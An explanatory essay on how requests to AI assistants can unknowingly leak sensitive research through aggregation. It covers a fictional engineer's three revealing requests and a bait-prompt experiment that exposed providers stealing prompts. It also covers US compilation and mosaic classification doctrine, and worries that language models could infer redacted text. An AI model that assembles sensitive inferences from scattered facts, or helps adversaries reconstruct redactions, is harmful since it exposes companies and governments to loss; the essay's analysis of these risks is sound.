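# How AI assistants should handle requests that unknowingly leak strategically sensitive research details

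## What does it mean to leak research details without knowing it?

Researchers and engineers use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to repair code, edit papers, read the literature and plan purchases. Nearly every such request sends some details of the user's work to another company's computers. Most of these details are harmless, but a competitor or foreign government that collected enough of them could learn something the user or their employer wanted to keep private. This is aggregation risk, the risk that individually harmless details reveal something sensitive when combined.

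Hedda Roos, a fictional engineer, works at Pellworth Materials, a fictional company that makes heat-resistant coatings for metal parts. In early March she asks an assistant to find the bug in a script that heats a laboratory furnace to 840 °C and holds it there for six hours. Two weeks later she pastes in the abstract of a conference talk and asks the assistant to improve the English. The abstract describes a coating that doesn't crack on curved parts, but the company's lawyers have struck the sentence about how Pellworth makes it. In April she asks which suppliers could deliver 400 kilograms of powder K a month.

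None of these details is secret by itself. Furnaces run at 840 °C for many reasons, the abstract will be public in June, and plenty of companies buy powder K. But suppose every other manufacturer has to fire this kind of coating above 1,200 °C, which rules out the cheaper metals underneath. Someone who reads the three requests together learns that Pellworth has probably found a way to do it at 840 °C, that powder K may be the reason, and that the work has moved beyond laboratory experiments, which rarely use 400 kilograms a month. Although Pellworth has announced nothing, a rival would now know that firing at the lower temperature is possible and roughly where to look, which could save it years of failed attempts.

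Roos knows that the process is confidential, and she would never type a description of it into a chat window. What she doesn't notice is that she has described it anyway, in three instalments. This is an unknowing leak: a disclosure by someone who does not realise that the details are sensitive, alone or together. (People can also deliberately spread a harmful task over innocent-looking requests, which is a separate problem.)

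Chat interfaces make it easy to leak research details by accident because a prompt accepts anything, while a web form asks for particular fields. *Managing Confidential Data and Transparency Policies in LLM-Empowered Science* (2025), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, warns that scientists may expose gene sequences, material formulas or proprietary algorithms in casual conversation. It also notes that the usual privacy filters look for personal data such as names and addresses, so they miss details like a furnace temperature. The CSIRO researchers built a tool that flags scientific details too, including ones that a user implies without stating.

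### Disclosure by the user and disclosure by the answer

In Roos's case, the user discloses her own sensitive material by putting it into requests. The harm depends on who reads those requests, and there may be none if only the machine ever processes them.

In disclosure by the answer, the assistant reveals sensitive information to the user. For example, an analyst at a rival firm asks an assistant what Pellworth is likely to launch next year. The assistant finds the conference abstract, a job advertisement for someone with experience of low-temperature furnaces, and a powder supplier's press release about a new customer in Pellworth's town. It combines them and replies that Pellworth has probably developed a coating that it can fire at low temperature. The assistant produced this sensitive knowledge even though nobody had typed in a secret. The harm depends on who asked and what that person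 does next.

The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Deleting Roos's chat history would help with the first problem but not the second, where every detail was already public. The analyst may also be doing nothing improper. Working out what competitors are doing from public sources is a normal job, and people did it with newspaper cuttings long before AI assistants existed.

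### What makes a detail strategically sensitive

A detail counts as strategically sensitive here if a rival company or a hostile state would gain a real advantage from it, so plenty of private information doesn't qualify. The clearest example is a state secret, which a government has formally classified because its release would damage national security. Leaking one harms the country as a whole and sometimes particular people, such as soldiers or informants.

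Governments also require a licence to send some unclassified technical knowledge abroad, often because it is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. If Pellworth's coating worked on jet engine blades, the firing schedule might fall under these controls even though nobody at the company has ever worked on a weapon. Roos could then cause a legal problem for her employer as well as a security problem for her government.

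For most companies, the more immediate concern is trade secrets. A trade secret has commercial value because competitors don't know it, and the law generally protects it only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. When an employee leaks one, the employer bears the loss, which is usually permanent. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *What should we know about AI risks?* lists both trade secrets and "strategically important information" among the things that can leak through AI tools, which suggests that at least one intelligence agency considers commercial leaks part of its work.

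Unpublished findings are harder to classify. A newly discovered weakness in a widely used encryption method has obvious security value, and releasing it early would hurt people with no connection to the researcher. An unpublished proof or a new enzyme mostly matters to the people who hoped to publish it first. Losing that chance is still a real loss, and the best-known disputes of 2026 were about it.

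In nearly all of these cases, someone other than the person typing bears much of the harm. Roos can choose to risk her own privacy, but the process belongs to Pellworth.

### What the provider keeps and who reads it

Roos's requests go first to the provider, the company that runs the AI service and can see, store or review requests, depending on its terms. The provider matters most for aggregation risk because the history of one account may hold all three requests, in order and with dates. Anybody with access to that account could then read them together, without having to match up fragments from different places.

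Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that humans were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats could include sensitive personal information. Cox drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts. This is good evidence that human review happens, but weaker evidence of aggregation risk, since a reviewer who sees one chat at a time would see Roos's script but not her question about powder.

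A provider that promises not to train on users' data may still look at it, though users often assume otherwise. According to Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of Tom Howarth's 20 October 2026 report for *Science*, a contract can rule out training but still let the provider store conversations, review them or analyse them in de-identified form. There may also be exceptions for safety review or for chats on which the user gave feedback, and deleting a conversation may not immediately erase every copy. Howarth also raised the possibility that a provider could analyse many conversations together to learn which problems a field is close to solving.

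### Resellers, break-ins and the Dragos experiment

Many requests pass through other companies before reaching the one that runs the model. A user's app may buy access from an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which sends the request to one of many inference providers, the companies whose machines run the models. Some providers pass it on again. Each company along the way can see the full prompt and response.

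Outsiders had few ways to check what happened along this chain until the industrial security company Dragos recently found one. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November, reports the results. HD Moore is Dragos's chief research officer and created Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing computer security.

From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts containing bait to widely used AI services. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, gives the clearest account of the design. The bait might be an access key to an empty account at Amazon's cloud service, a password for a remote computer, a unique web address or a reference to a private code repository. The researchers put each secret in only one prompt, sent that prompt to only one provider, and controlled the systems the secrets would work on. If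 a stranger tried one of the secrets, which they could not have obtained innocently, the team could look up which prompt it came from and which provider had received it.

Strangers used many of the planted secrets. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. At the largest one, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred of the Amazon keys. Within hours they were trying out some of those keys, and they also looked for other login details and attempted to create accounts for themselves. Real customers' requests had passed through the same machines, and Dragos thought the attackers had almost certainly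 copied those too.

Other leaks did not require a break-in. The anoni.net community's digest, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), describes a resale market in which requests go to the seller with the lowest price. A seller who switches on logging can read and keep the customer's prompts. The sellers whom Dragos traced looked like private individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to the researchers' test servers one by one.

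The digest also covers a Chinese AI laboratory whose systems opened web addresses from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. The share was about two thirds among requests with a privacy setting, so the setting evidently did not prevent this. These settings told providers not to collect data, or asked for "zero data retention", under which a provider does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. Attackers also stole some requests with the zero-retention setting in the break-ins, and Moore said that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

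The companies' responses support some of this. On 22 November, the aggregator OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is a provider's access point for one model. It withdrew the status from some endpoints only as a precaution, and said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It also linked to a notice in which one provider, Together, acknowledged "prompt leakage" for requests from June and July. Two days later, the Chinese company MiniMax explained that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of those addresses, including in requests marked for zero retention. MiniMax said it had found no other disclosure of prompts or responses to third parties in the requests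 it checked. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised users of three of them to treat any confidential information they had sent as leaked.

How much should this worry Roos? The experiment proves that outsiders steal and read prompts, which before November was mostly a suspicion. But it doesn't give the odds that any one prompt will leak. The three breached companies are a small part of a large market, and by Dragos's own advice a user who deals directly with the company that runs the model has the least exposure. (Even there the team recorded some large American providers opening web addresses again after the request was over.)

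The bait also detects only people who try to use it. Trying a stolen key trips an alarm, but quietly reading about a furnace schedule does not, so Dragos would have missed any reader who was interested in research. The visible attackers wanted credentials, and there is no sign that they cared about anything else. The result is therefore a minimum count of the people who read prompts, and it provides almost no evidence about industrial espionage.

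Timing also affects how much an attacker gets. An attacker who copied everything during two days in April would get Roos's question about powder K but miss the script and the abstract. That gives her some protection, unless she made all three requests in one long conversation. Chat software commonly resends the earlier messages with each new one, because the model does not otherwise remember them, so one stolen request could contain the details from all three.

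### Training data

Users seem to be most aware of leaks through training, in which a provider trains its next model on old conversations, the model memorises a passage, and a stranger later gets it to repeat that passage. Help Net Security's *AI prompt confidentiality and false citations worry researchers* describes a study in which a team from the University of Texas at Austin and Microsoft watched 15 researchers work with AI tools. Two of the 15 raised the confidentiality of their prompts, and one feared that training on prompts "has the potential to leak your research question or research data."

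There is much less evidence for this route than for theft. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service states that a third party who prompts an AI system skilfully may get it to reveal what users have entered, but it does not demonstrate this or measure how often it happens. Its main example is from 2023, when Samsung employees entered trade secrets into a chatbot. The incident shows that employees enter secrets, but not that anyone outside the company retrieved them. The Service says only that unintended recipients might have had access.

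Language models memorise some of their training text, especially passages that appear many times, so a model is unlikely to memorise a debugging session that happened once. To leak Roos's process this way, it would have to retain three scattered details, link them to the same company and produce them for somebody who knew to ask. That could happen, but it would probably be far easier to get the details from a provider's stored logs or a dishonest reseller.

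### Two disputes without proof

In September 2026, two scientists publicly asked whether work they had shared with an AI tool had ended up in the research of the company that ran it. This would be an unusual leak, because the company running the tool is also the scientists' rival.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked for a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Zhang (2026), in *AI开始"抢跑"，科研规则面临新考验*, reports that Buckmaster announced their progress on 7 September and posted a paper that solved a simplified version. The next day OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, extensively, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI could have trained its model on what they typed into it. OpenAI denied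 this and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had had access to the pair's results before they became public. According to Research POP, the company also said that its investigation had confirmed that the pair's recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the result.

The second case came from biology. On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system by searching large amounts of DNA data. Claude had found that certain reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, sit next to repeated DNA sequences like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a doctoral student in computational biology at the University of Copenhagen, objected a few days later. He and his colleagues had studied related enzymes since 2022 and had shared unpublished drafts with Claude during that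 work. He saw a clear overlap between their research and Claude's finding, including the repeated sequences. Anthropic replied that it had not known of earlier research describing the same biology, that Claude's contribution was to recognise that the enzymes belonged to a larger system, and that it had not trained Claude on transcripts of users' conversations.

Neither scientist claimed to have proof. Rodríguez Mestre said he could not tell whether his group's work had influenced the announcement. The denials are also hard to check, since only the companies can see their training data and logs.

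The striking timing in the Buckmaster case is weak evidence of a leak, because Navier–Stokes is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics and an AI company would plausibly have pointed its agents at it with or without a hint. The enzymes are a much more obscure subject, so an overlap there is harder to put down to chance. But the raw material was DNA sequence data, and two groups that search similar data for odd patterns may well find the same ones. Zhang reports a more general view from Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, that accumulated human knowledge is enough for AI agents to keep making discoveries even if they never touch a scientist's private data. That seems right, and it means that researchers will lose more races to AI companies whether or not anything leaks, and that a real leak would be very hard to tell from an independent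 discovery.

Some scientists have changed their habits anyway. Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproductive epigenetics at the University of Münster, now uses AI only to check code for errors, and first replaces the names of parameters and variables with generic labels. Samuel Mehr, an auditory scientist at the University of Auckland, has banned students in the lab from uploading protected information to commercial models. Laurentino's method would help Roos a little, because the relabelled script would no longer mention coatings, though it may still contain the number 840. Relabelling wouldn't help with the search for a powder supplier, because the assistant needs the powder's name to find one.

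### Routes that start with the assistant's own work, or with someone else

An assistant that acts on the user's behalf can also leak details through its web searches. CSIRO notes more generally that information may pass unnoticed through outside tools whose privacy policies the user has never seen. If Roos's assistant looks for powder suppliers by itself, the search company and perhaps the suppliers learn what she wants and how much of it.

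Other people can leak a researcher's details, even if the researcher never uses AI. Zhang relays a warning from the *Financial Times* that outside reviewers may expose unpublished ideas by uploading confidential grant applications to an AI model. The Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of medical research, is among those that have banned the practice.

Finally, details can leak through the text that the user publishes, even if nobody steals the conversation and the provider handles it carefully. Suppose Roos returns to her March conversation and asks the assistant to make the abstract more specific. The furnace script is still in the conversation, so the assistant might well add that the coating is "fired at 840 °C". The edit is accurate and improves the abstract, but if Roos only skims it before submitting, the sentence that Pellworth's lawyers removed will be back in when the conference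 prints the abstract in June.

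## When does a collection of unclassified facts become secret?

Governments worried about aggregation risk long before chatbots existed. The United States has written rules about when officials may treat a collection of individually harmless documents as secret, and its judges and security officers have disagreed about those rules for decades.

American classification rules don't apply to a private company like Pellworth. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had others produce for it, and they may not use classification to restrain competition. The rules are still worth knowing because people have had to apply them to real documents and have found where they fail.

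### The test in Executive Order 13526

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets a general standard under which an authorised official may classify information only after concluding that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also belong to one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence sources, or scientific matters relating to national security. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official must leave the information unclassified.

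Section 1.7(e) extends this standard to compilations, which are collections of existing items of information. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" between them. That association or relationship must meet the ordinary standard for classification and must not already be revealed in the individual items.

A fictional navy laboratory at Harrow Point lists Dr Lind as a sonar specialist in its public staff directory, and an unclassified travel record shows that Dr Lind spends every second week at a submarine base. Together, the two documents suggest that the submarines there are getting new sonar. If the navy would classify that fact on its own, it may classify the two documents as a compilation, because neither reveals the fact alone. But if the travel record already gave the purpose of the trips as "sonar installation",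 the compilation would add nothing, and the navy should have classified the travel record itself. Nor could the navy classify ten thousand travel records as a compilation if together they showed only that the staff travel a lot.

The 2009 order still seems to be in force. Klein (2024) noted in *AI and Declassification* that the Biden administration planned to revise the classification orders before the end of that year, but the Congressional Research Service (2025) still treated it as current in December 2025. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, from September 2026, complains that executive orders still govern almost all classification and urges Congress to legislate. There is no sign that anyone has amended section 1.7(e).

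According to the Federation of American Scientists, the wording on compilations already appeared in the earlier Executive Order 13292, and in July 2008 the head of the US Navy told classifiers to give compilations more attention because the navy's networks now carried so much data. The Federation called classifying compilations a disputed policy that is easy to misuse, since it depends even more on personal judgement than ordinary classification does.

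### Quist's case against secret compilations

Arvin Quist was a classification officer at Oak Ridge, a centre of American nuclear work. His report for the Department of Energy, *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), argued that officials should not classify a collection of unclassified facts. The executive order of the time had no two-part test, but it let officials consider the damage a disclosure could do "in the context of other information".

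Quist's practical objection is that classifying such a compilation doesn't work. If every item in it is unclassified, nobody is guarding them, and an adversary can collect them and make the same compilation. The government then pays for secrecy it doesn't get. Staff also take the "Secret" stamp less seriously when they see it on things anyone could find out.

Quist's keystone principle is that a secret cannot be divided into parts that are all unclassified. If a classified photograph is cut into jigsaw pieces, at least one key piece has to stay classified, or anyone could put the photograph back together. The principle implies that truly unclassified pieces can never add up to a secret. If they seem to, someone wrongly left one of them unclassified, and the remedy is to find that piece and classify it.

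*Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist's later book chapter under the same title, tells classifiers to avoid such mistakes by assuming that whoever receives a fact is highly qualified in the field and knows all the related unclassified information. Pellworth's lawyers were following the keystone principle when they cut one sentence from the conference abstract. They protected what they took to be the key piece, but they didn't know about the furnace script.

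Quist's rule covers only bare compilations, to which the compiler has added nothing of substance. Examples are a road atlas's table of distances between cities and an alphabetical list of a town's residents. A clerk with no knowledge of the subject could produce either. The rule does not cover a handbook of chemical data, because an expert has decided which measurements are reliable enough to include. Nor does it cover a review article in which an expert judges which findings to believe.

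Quist accepts that a collection of facts may be secret when an expert has added substance to it. The collection should be classified if the addition is itself secret, or if the addition reveals a secret when connected with the existing facts. Quist presents this as the ordinary way to judge any document.

*Halperin v. National Security Council*, a 1978 case that Quist discusses, shows how little information a compilation can add and still be secret. Someone had requested a list of the Council's policy study titles, including the unclassified ones. The government objected that the list was in date order, so a foreign analyst could match the studies to world events and learn what worried the White House and how quickly it reacted. Quist reads the dates as the information the compilation added. The judge let the Council withhold the whole list, but left open a later request for the unclassified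 titles in scrambled order.

Trade secret law, which does apply to Pellworth, has a similar rule. Quist explains that a combination of industrial steps can be a trade secret even if every step is well known, provided the combination is unique and gives its owner an advantage. The law does not protect a mere list of common workshop practices.

Quist also separates compilation from association. An ordinary valve is not secret, but the fact that a classified project uses it may be, because that could show what the project is building. Officials have long been allowed to classify such links, and Quist does not object. Quist thinks many supposed secret compilations are really associations that somebody overlooked, and partly blames the Defense Department's habit of marking each paragraph of a document separately, which makes it easy to miss what two paragraphs reveal together.

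Quist and Section 1.7(e) of today's order both require an association among the facts, so neither would classify facts merely because they have been collected. They differ on what to protect. The order lets officials leave every item unclassified and classify only the collection, while Quist wants them to find the item or link that gives the secret away and protect that.

### Can zero damage add up to something?

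Quist also makes an arithmetic argument. The US system has three levels of secrecy, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, for information whose release would do increasingly grave damage. Suppose that releasing one Confidential item does 1 unit of damage, one Secret item 100 and one Top Secret item 10,000. An unclassified item does zero damage by definition. Any number of zeros adds up to zero, so a compilation of unclassified items should be unclassified too.

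The trouble is that this assumes what it needs to prove. It treats the damage from a collection as the sum of the damage from each item, and whether that is true is exactly what the two sides disagree about. A door key that someone finds in the street is useless without the address, and the address is useless to a burglar without the key. A burglar who has both can walk in. The harm comes from the pair, so it doesn't show up when you value the key and the address separately. (There is also a numerical proof that two facts can each be uninformative about a question and still settle it together.)

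Quist could answer that somebody should have protected the key piece. This is the keystone principle, and it's a much better argument than the arithmetic. It works well when one office holds all the pieces and decides what to release before any are out, but badly when the pieces belong to different people or when a disclosure years later turns a harmless fact into the key piece. Nobody at Pellworth would have marked "840 °C" as confidential in a generic furnace script. It became the key piece only when the same person asked for help with an abstract about coatings.

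Protecting every fact that might one day help reveal a secret would be very expensive. Quist quotes a 1959 bulletin from the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, about shipping records that are each trivial but together reveal how much material a plant produces. The Commission's solution was to classify enough of the records that nobody could assemble a revealing number of them, which stops the leak but makes a large number of trivial records secret.

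Oddly, Quist does add up damage when the items are already classified. On the same scale, 100 different Confidential items do as much damage as one Secret item, so a document containing all 100 ought to be Secret. Quist thinks this is sound in theory but gives up on it in practice, because an employee cleared only for Confidential material could read one report with 60 such items and another with 50 more, and would then know something Secret without anyone having broken a rule. Roos's three requests create the same difficulty, because people pick up and pass on facts over weeks and nobody keeps a running total.

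### The missile-silo puzzle

Quist's chapter also repeats a puzzle from a 1982 article by E. Smith in a journal for classification managers. Suppose the location of one American missile silo is unclassified, but a list of all 500 locations is classified. Would a list of 23 be classified, or a list of 499?

Any cut-off looks arbitrary. If the limit is 300 items, a list of 299 is nearly as useful and still legal, and two people can get around the limit by asking for 250 each. Avoiding numbers doesn't help much. Quist describes guides for secure communications equipment under which a "substantially complete" inventory was classified, and asks whether that meant 75 per cent or 99. Whoever used such a guide had to pick a figure, which was a decision the rules reserve for more senior officials.

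Counting locations is a poor way to measure harm. An enemy who wants to destroy every missile in one strike gains fairly little from 250 locations and almost everything from 499, while a saboteur needs only one. If the silos stand in a regular pattern, 23 might be enough to work out where the others are. It is better to ask what somebody could do or work out with the list, which is close to asking what association it reveals. Even then, nobody can say exactly where between 250 and 499 locations the list becomes good enough for a first strike.

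A very similar case reached the courts in *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), which Quist recounts. A newspaper reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 of the army's major combat units. An army regulation stated that a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The trial judge ordered the release of the ratings and pointed out that different people could each ask for one unit's. The army replied that it would have noticed such a scheme early on and refused. The appeals court sided with the army, relying heavily on sworn statements from generals that the ratings had always been secret. Immediately after first turning the reporter down, the army had changed its regulation to make a single unit's ratings Confidential. By Quist's principle, it should have classified them that way from the start.

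### The mosaic theory in court

Most of these cases arise under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) explains that one of the Act's exemptions incorporates the president's classification order, so agencies can refuse to release properly classified records. Agencies often support a refusal with the mosaic theory, the claim that an adversary can combine scattered, harmless facts into something damaging.

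In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court gave this reasoning great weight. Between 1953 and 1966, the CIA had funded MKULTRA, a research project meant to counter Soviet and Chinese advances in brainwashing and interrogation, and had contracted parts of it out to universities and research foundations. In 1977, Sims and another requester asked for the names of the researchers and their institutions. The Court ruled that the CIA could withhold the researchers' names as intelligence sources, and the institutions' names because someone who knew about the project might use them to identify the researchers.

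This use of the idea is fairly convincing because the secret (a person's identity) and the harmless-looking fact (the name of a university) are both specific, and anyone can follow the step from the university to the person. The judgment also went much further than that. The Department of Justice welcomed it for recognising the "wide-ranging authority" of the Director of Central Intelligence and the role of "seemingly innocuous sources" in intelligence work.

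Lower courts followed *Sims*. A Department of Justice brief (1989) described an appeals court that relied on the decision and declined to second-guess the Director unless there was bad faith or some other compelling sign of a mistake. The trial judge in that case had at least read the withheld documents and a secret statement from the CIA.

Hardly anyone denies that unclassified facts can combine to do harm. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the theory uncontroversial as a description of the world, but observes that people usually offer it as an argument. The general possibility doesn't establish that a particular fact will combine with others to do harm, which is closer to what an agency has to show if it wants to keep a document secret.

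The best-known criticism along these lines is *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), which David Pozen wrote as a law student at Yale. Pozen found that agencies had pressed mosaic claims more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He considered the theory "essentially valid" but thought that agencies applied it in ways nobody could falsify, which made it easy to abuse and overextend. He argued that judges should examine such claims more closely, although precedent pointed the other way.

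Mosaic claims are hard to test because a judge would have to know which other facts the adversary already holds. The agency may not know this, and if it does, it won't want to say. Almost any document could be the missing tile in some mosaic. If the agency releases a document and nothing bad happens, that proves little, since the adversary may not have found the other tiles yet. A judge who can't test the claim and doesn't want to be responsible for a disaster will usually defer to the agency.

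Courts can still make some checks without knowing anything about the adversary. In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), another case in Quist's chapter, the Defense Department had classified bulletins that listed abstracts of technical reports. The appeals court accepted the compilation theory but sent the case back to the trial court with questions, including whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a catalogue available in public libraries.

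### Language models as mosaic-builders

Recent writers argue that language models make mosaics much easier to assemble. Adam Klein, a former chair of the US government's Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, is concerned that models might help a foreign intelligence service guess the redacted parts of declassified documents. He says models can pick up patterns that people miss, such as a habit of describing a particular technology with certain adjectives. He adds that they let a few analysts get through far more documents, whereas previously a service had to ration its experts on the United States.

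The length of a redaction box shows roughly how many characters it hides. Klein also points out that an adversary could train a model on stolen classified documents to guess the hidden text, and that pairs of the same document with and without redactions would be especially useful. Many of the guesses would be wrong, but a human analyst could discard those and follow up the promising ones.

Requests for records raise a related worry. Seldon's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks* describes a thesis by Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Requesters don't have to explain why they want records, so someone could send many requests over time and use AI to combine the answers into a picture of how a law-enforcement agency operates. The trial judge in *Taylor* noticed the same loophole. The army replied that it would have spotted the scheme,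 but that is harder to believe if the requests go to several agencies under several names.

Klein and Seldon both argue about what could happen, and neither reports an experiment in which a model recovered a real secret from public pieces. But Klein warned in August 2024 that a document that is safe from today's models may not be safe from next year's. Models have improved a lot since then, and nobody can take back the documents that were already released.

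If Klein is right that inference has become easier, the change affects both sides of the older dispute. Quist's hypothetical reader, an expert who has read everything unclassified on the subject, used to be only a cautious assumption. Anyone with a good model now has access to something close to that reader, so secrets that depended on nobody bothering to connect the pieces are in more danger. Classifying a bare compilation also becomes less useful. Quist considered an exception for compilations that take a great deal of work, since secrecy would force an adversary to repeat the work, but rejected it because clerical effort isn't expertise. That work now takes much less effort, so the exception would protect even less.

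Models may also offer a partial answer to Pozen. Klein recommends that agencies test a proposed release by having models try to infer the hidden parts. Testers could check a mosaic claim in a similar way by giving a model all the relevant public facts, asking it the sensitive question, and then asking again with the disputed document added. If the answer goes from a vague guess to the right one, the agency has good grounds for its claim. If the answer doesn't change, the claim looks weaker but isn't refuted, because an adversary may have a better model or stolen files that the testers don't have.

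### Selecting and linking

Quist's contrast between the clerk and the expert is the most useful idea here for an AI assistant. Suppose the analyst at Pellworth's rival asks for every public document that mentions Pellworth, and the assistant returns 212 of them in date order. A clerk could have done that. When the analyst asks what Pellworth will launch next year, the assistant picks out three of the documents and explains how they fit together. To do this, it has to know that low-temperature firing would be remarkable for this kind of coating, and that the other 209 documents don't matter. People use assistants for this kind of expert selection, and even Quist would accept that it might turn public facts into a secret.

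Section 1.7(e) suggests checking whether the answer in such cases contains a link that none of the documents contains, and whether that link would be sensitive by itself. Both matter more than the number of details. Two other parts of the order guard against the vagueness that Pozen complained about. An official has to be able to describe the damage, and significant doubt counts against secrecy. If an assistant worries about a request but can't say what answering it would reveal, or how that would hurt anyone, its claim is too vague for a judge to test.

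The same questions distinguish Roos's requests. When the assistant fixes a bug in the furnace script, it doesn't connect any facts. If it adds the firing temperature to the abstract, it connects the temperature to the coating in a single public sentence, which is the association Pellworth needs to protect.

An assistant can also reveal a link without stating it. If it declines to tell the analyst what Pellworth is planning but returns the three relevant documents out of 212, it has done most of the expert's work.

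## What happened when governments tried to hold back research already in the open?

Judges who hear a mosaic claim have to guess whether an adversary could put the pieces together. A few cases show what tends to happen when someone does, or when someone is about to publish something officials want to stop.

### The Livermore experiment

The closest thing to a direct test took place at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In May 1964 the laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment, named after whichever country might be the next to want a bomb. It paid three young physicists, who had just received their doctorates and had never worked on weapons, to try to design one using only unclassified information. They had basic computing and technical support. The experiment ended in April 1967 after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory's own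 weapons experts apparently found the design credible. (The government has blacked out much of the summary it released, so it's hard to say more.)

The experiment is cleaner evidence than any court case, because the laboratory set the rules about what the physicists could use. The open literature of the 1960s evidently revealed more in combination than a reader would have guessed from any one article. But the physicists were highly trained and spent years on the problem, and a design on paper is a long way from a weapon. The experiment doesn't show whether people with less training would have made any progress.

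### The Progressive and the "born secret" rule

Most American secrets are secret because an official decided they should be. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to design, make or use nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, unless officials decide to release it. This "born secret" rule applies even to people who have never worked for the government and have read only library books, so in principle they can break the law by discussing what they have worked out for themselves. It also meant that the Livermore physicists were writing secrets from the start, although everything they read was public.

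The best-known test of the rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, an activist and former air force pilot with little scientific training, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, about what he believed was the secret of the hydrogen bomb. He drew on published material, conversations with people in the field and tours of weapons plants that the Department of Energy had approved. He wrote it because he thought secrecy kept ordinary citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons. An academic who received a draft passed it to the Department, which asked the magazine not to print it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

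Among other arguments, the government used a very strong form of the mosaic theory, claiming that even if every fact in the article was public, the facts could become secret once someone had drawn them together. Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary ban on publication. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't shown a grave enough danger. Warren thought this danger was grave enough, and wrote that wrongly ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also found that some important concepts in the article were not public, so his decision didn't depend on the mosaic argument alone.

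The ban lasted about six months, but the secret came out during that time. A researcher for the defence found weapons reports, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of a library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in the case, wrote a letter to a senator that covered much of the same ground as Morland's article, and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison paper printed the letter on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

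The lawsuit probably made things worse for the Department. Before it, a reader of Morland's article couldn't have known whether an amateur had got the physics right (he later corrected part of it himself). By going to court, the government revealed that he was close enough to worry about, and it gave people like Hansen a reason to try. Similarly, if an assistant reacted with alarm to the figure of 840 °C in Roos's script, anyone who later read the conversation would know which number mattered.

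Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule is compatible with freedom of the press. There is no public evidence that the article helped any country build a bomb. That is only weak evidence that it was harmless, since a country that had used it would be unlikely to say so.

### Gorman's dissertation

Unlike Morland, Sean Gorman, a doctoral student in public policy at George Mason University in Virginia, did not set out to expose a secret, so his case is much more like Roos's.

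For his dissertation, Gorman mapped the businesses and industries of the United States and the fibre-optic cables that connect them. He got all the information from public internet sites, according to Fox News' *Student Demonstrates That Some Information Is Too Much*. Blumenfeld (2003) reported in *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat* (*Washington Post*, 8 July 2003) that a professor had called the work "tedious and unimportant". By then, companies wanted to seize it and government officials wanted to suppress it.

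ScienceBlog's *George Mason University at Forefront of Homeland Security Efforts* quotes Gorman's colleague Schintler as saying that the map was a way to test mathematical models of how networks behave, and that the researchers could have used motorways or air traffic control instead. Gorman was first interested in what the data showed about economic development. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave people a reason to ask which cables an attacker would cut, he began to study the same data as a security question.

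By 2003 Gorman was asking that himself, so he eventually knew the map was sensitive. But he began the project as a study of economic development, when he had little reason to think so. A rule telling researchers to be careful with security research would not have caught it.

One Homeland Security official called Gorman's dissertation "a cookbook" for exploiting weaknesses in the country's infrastructure, and Fox News reported that some in the government wanted to classify it top secret. It's not clear how they could have, since officials can classify only what the government owns or controls, and Gorman was a student working with public data. Quist recommends protecting a key piece, but that would also have been hard because the pieces were already scattered across the internet.

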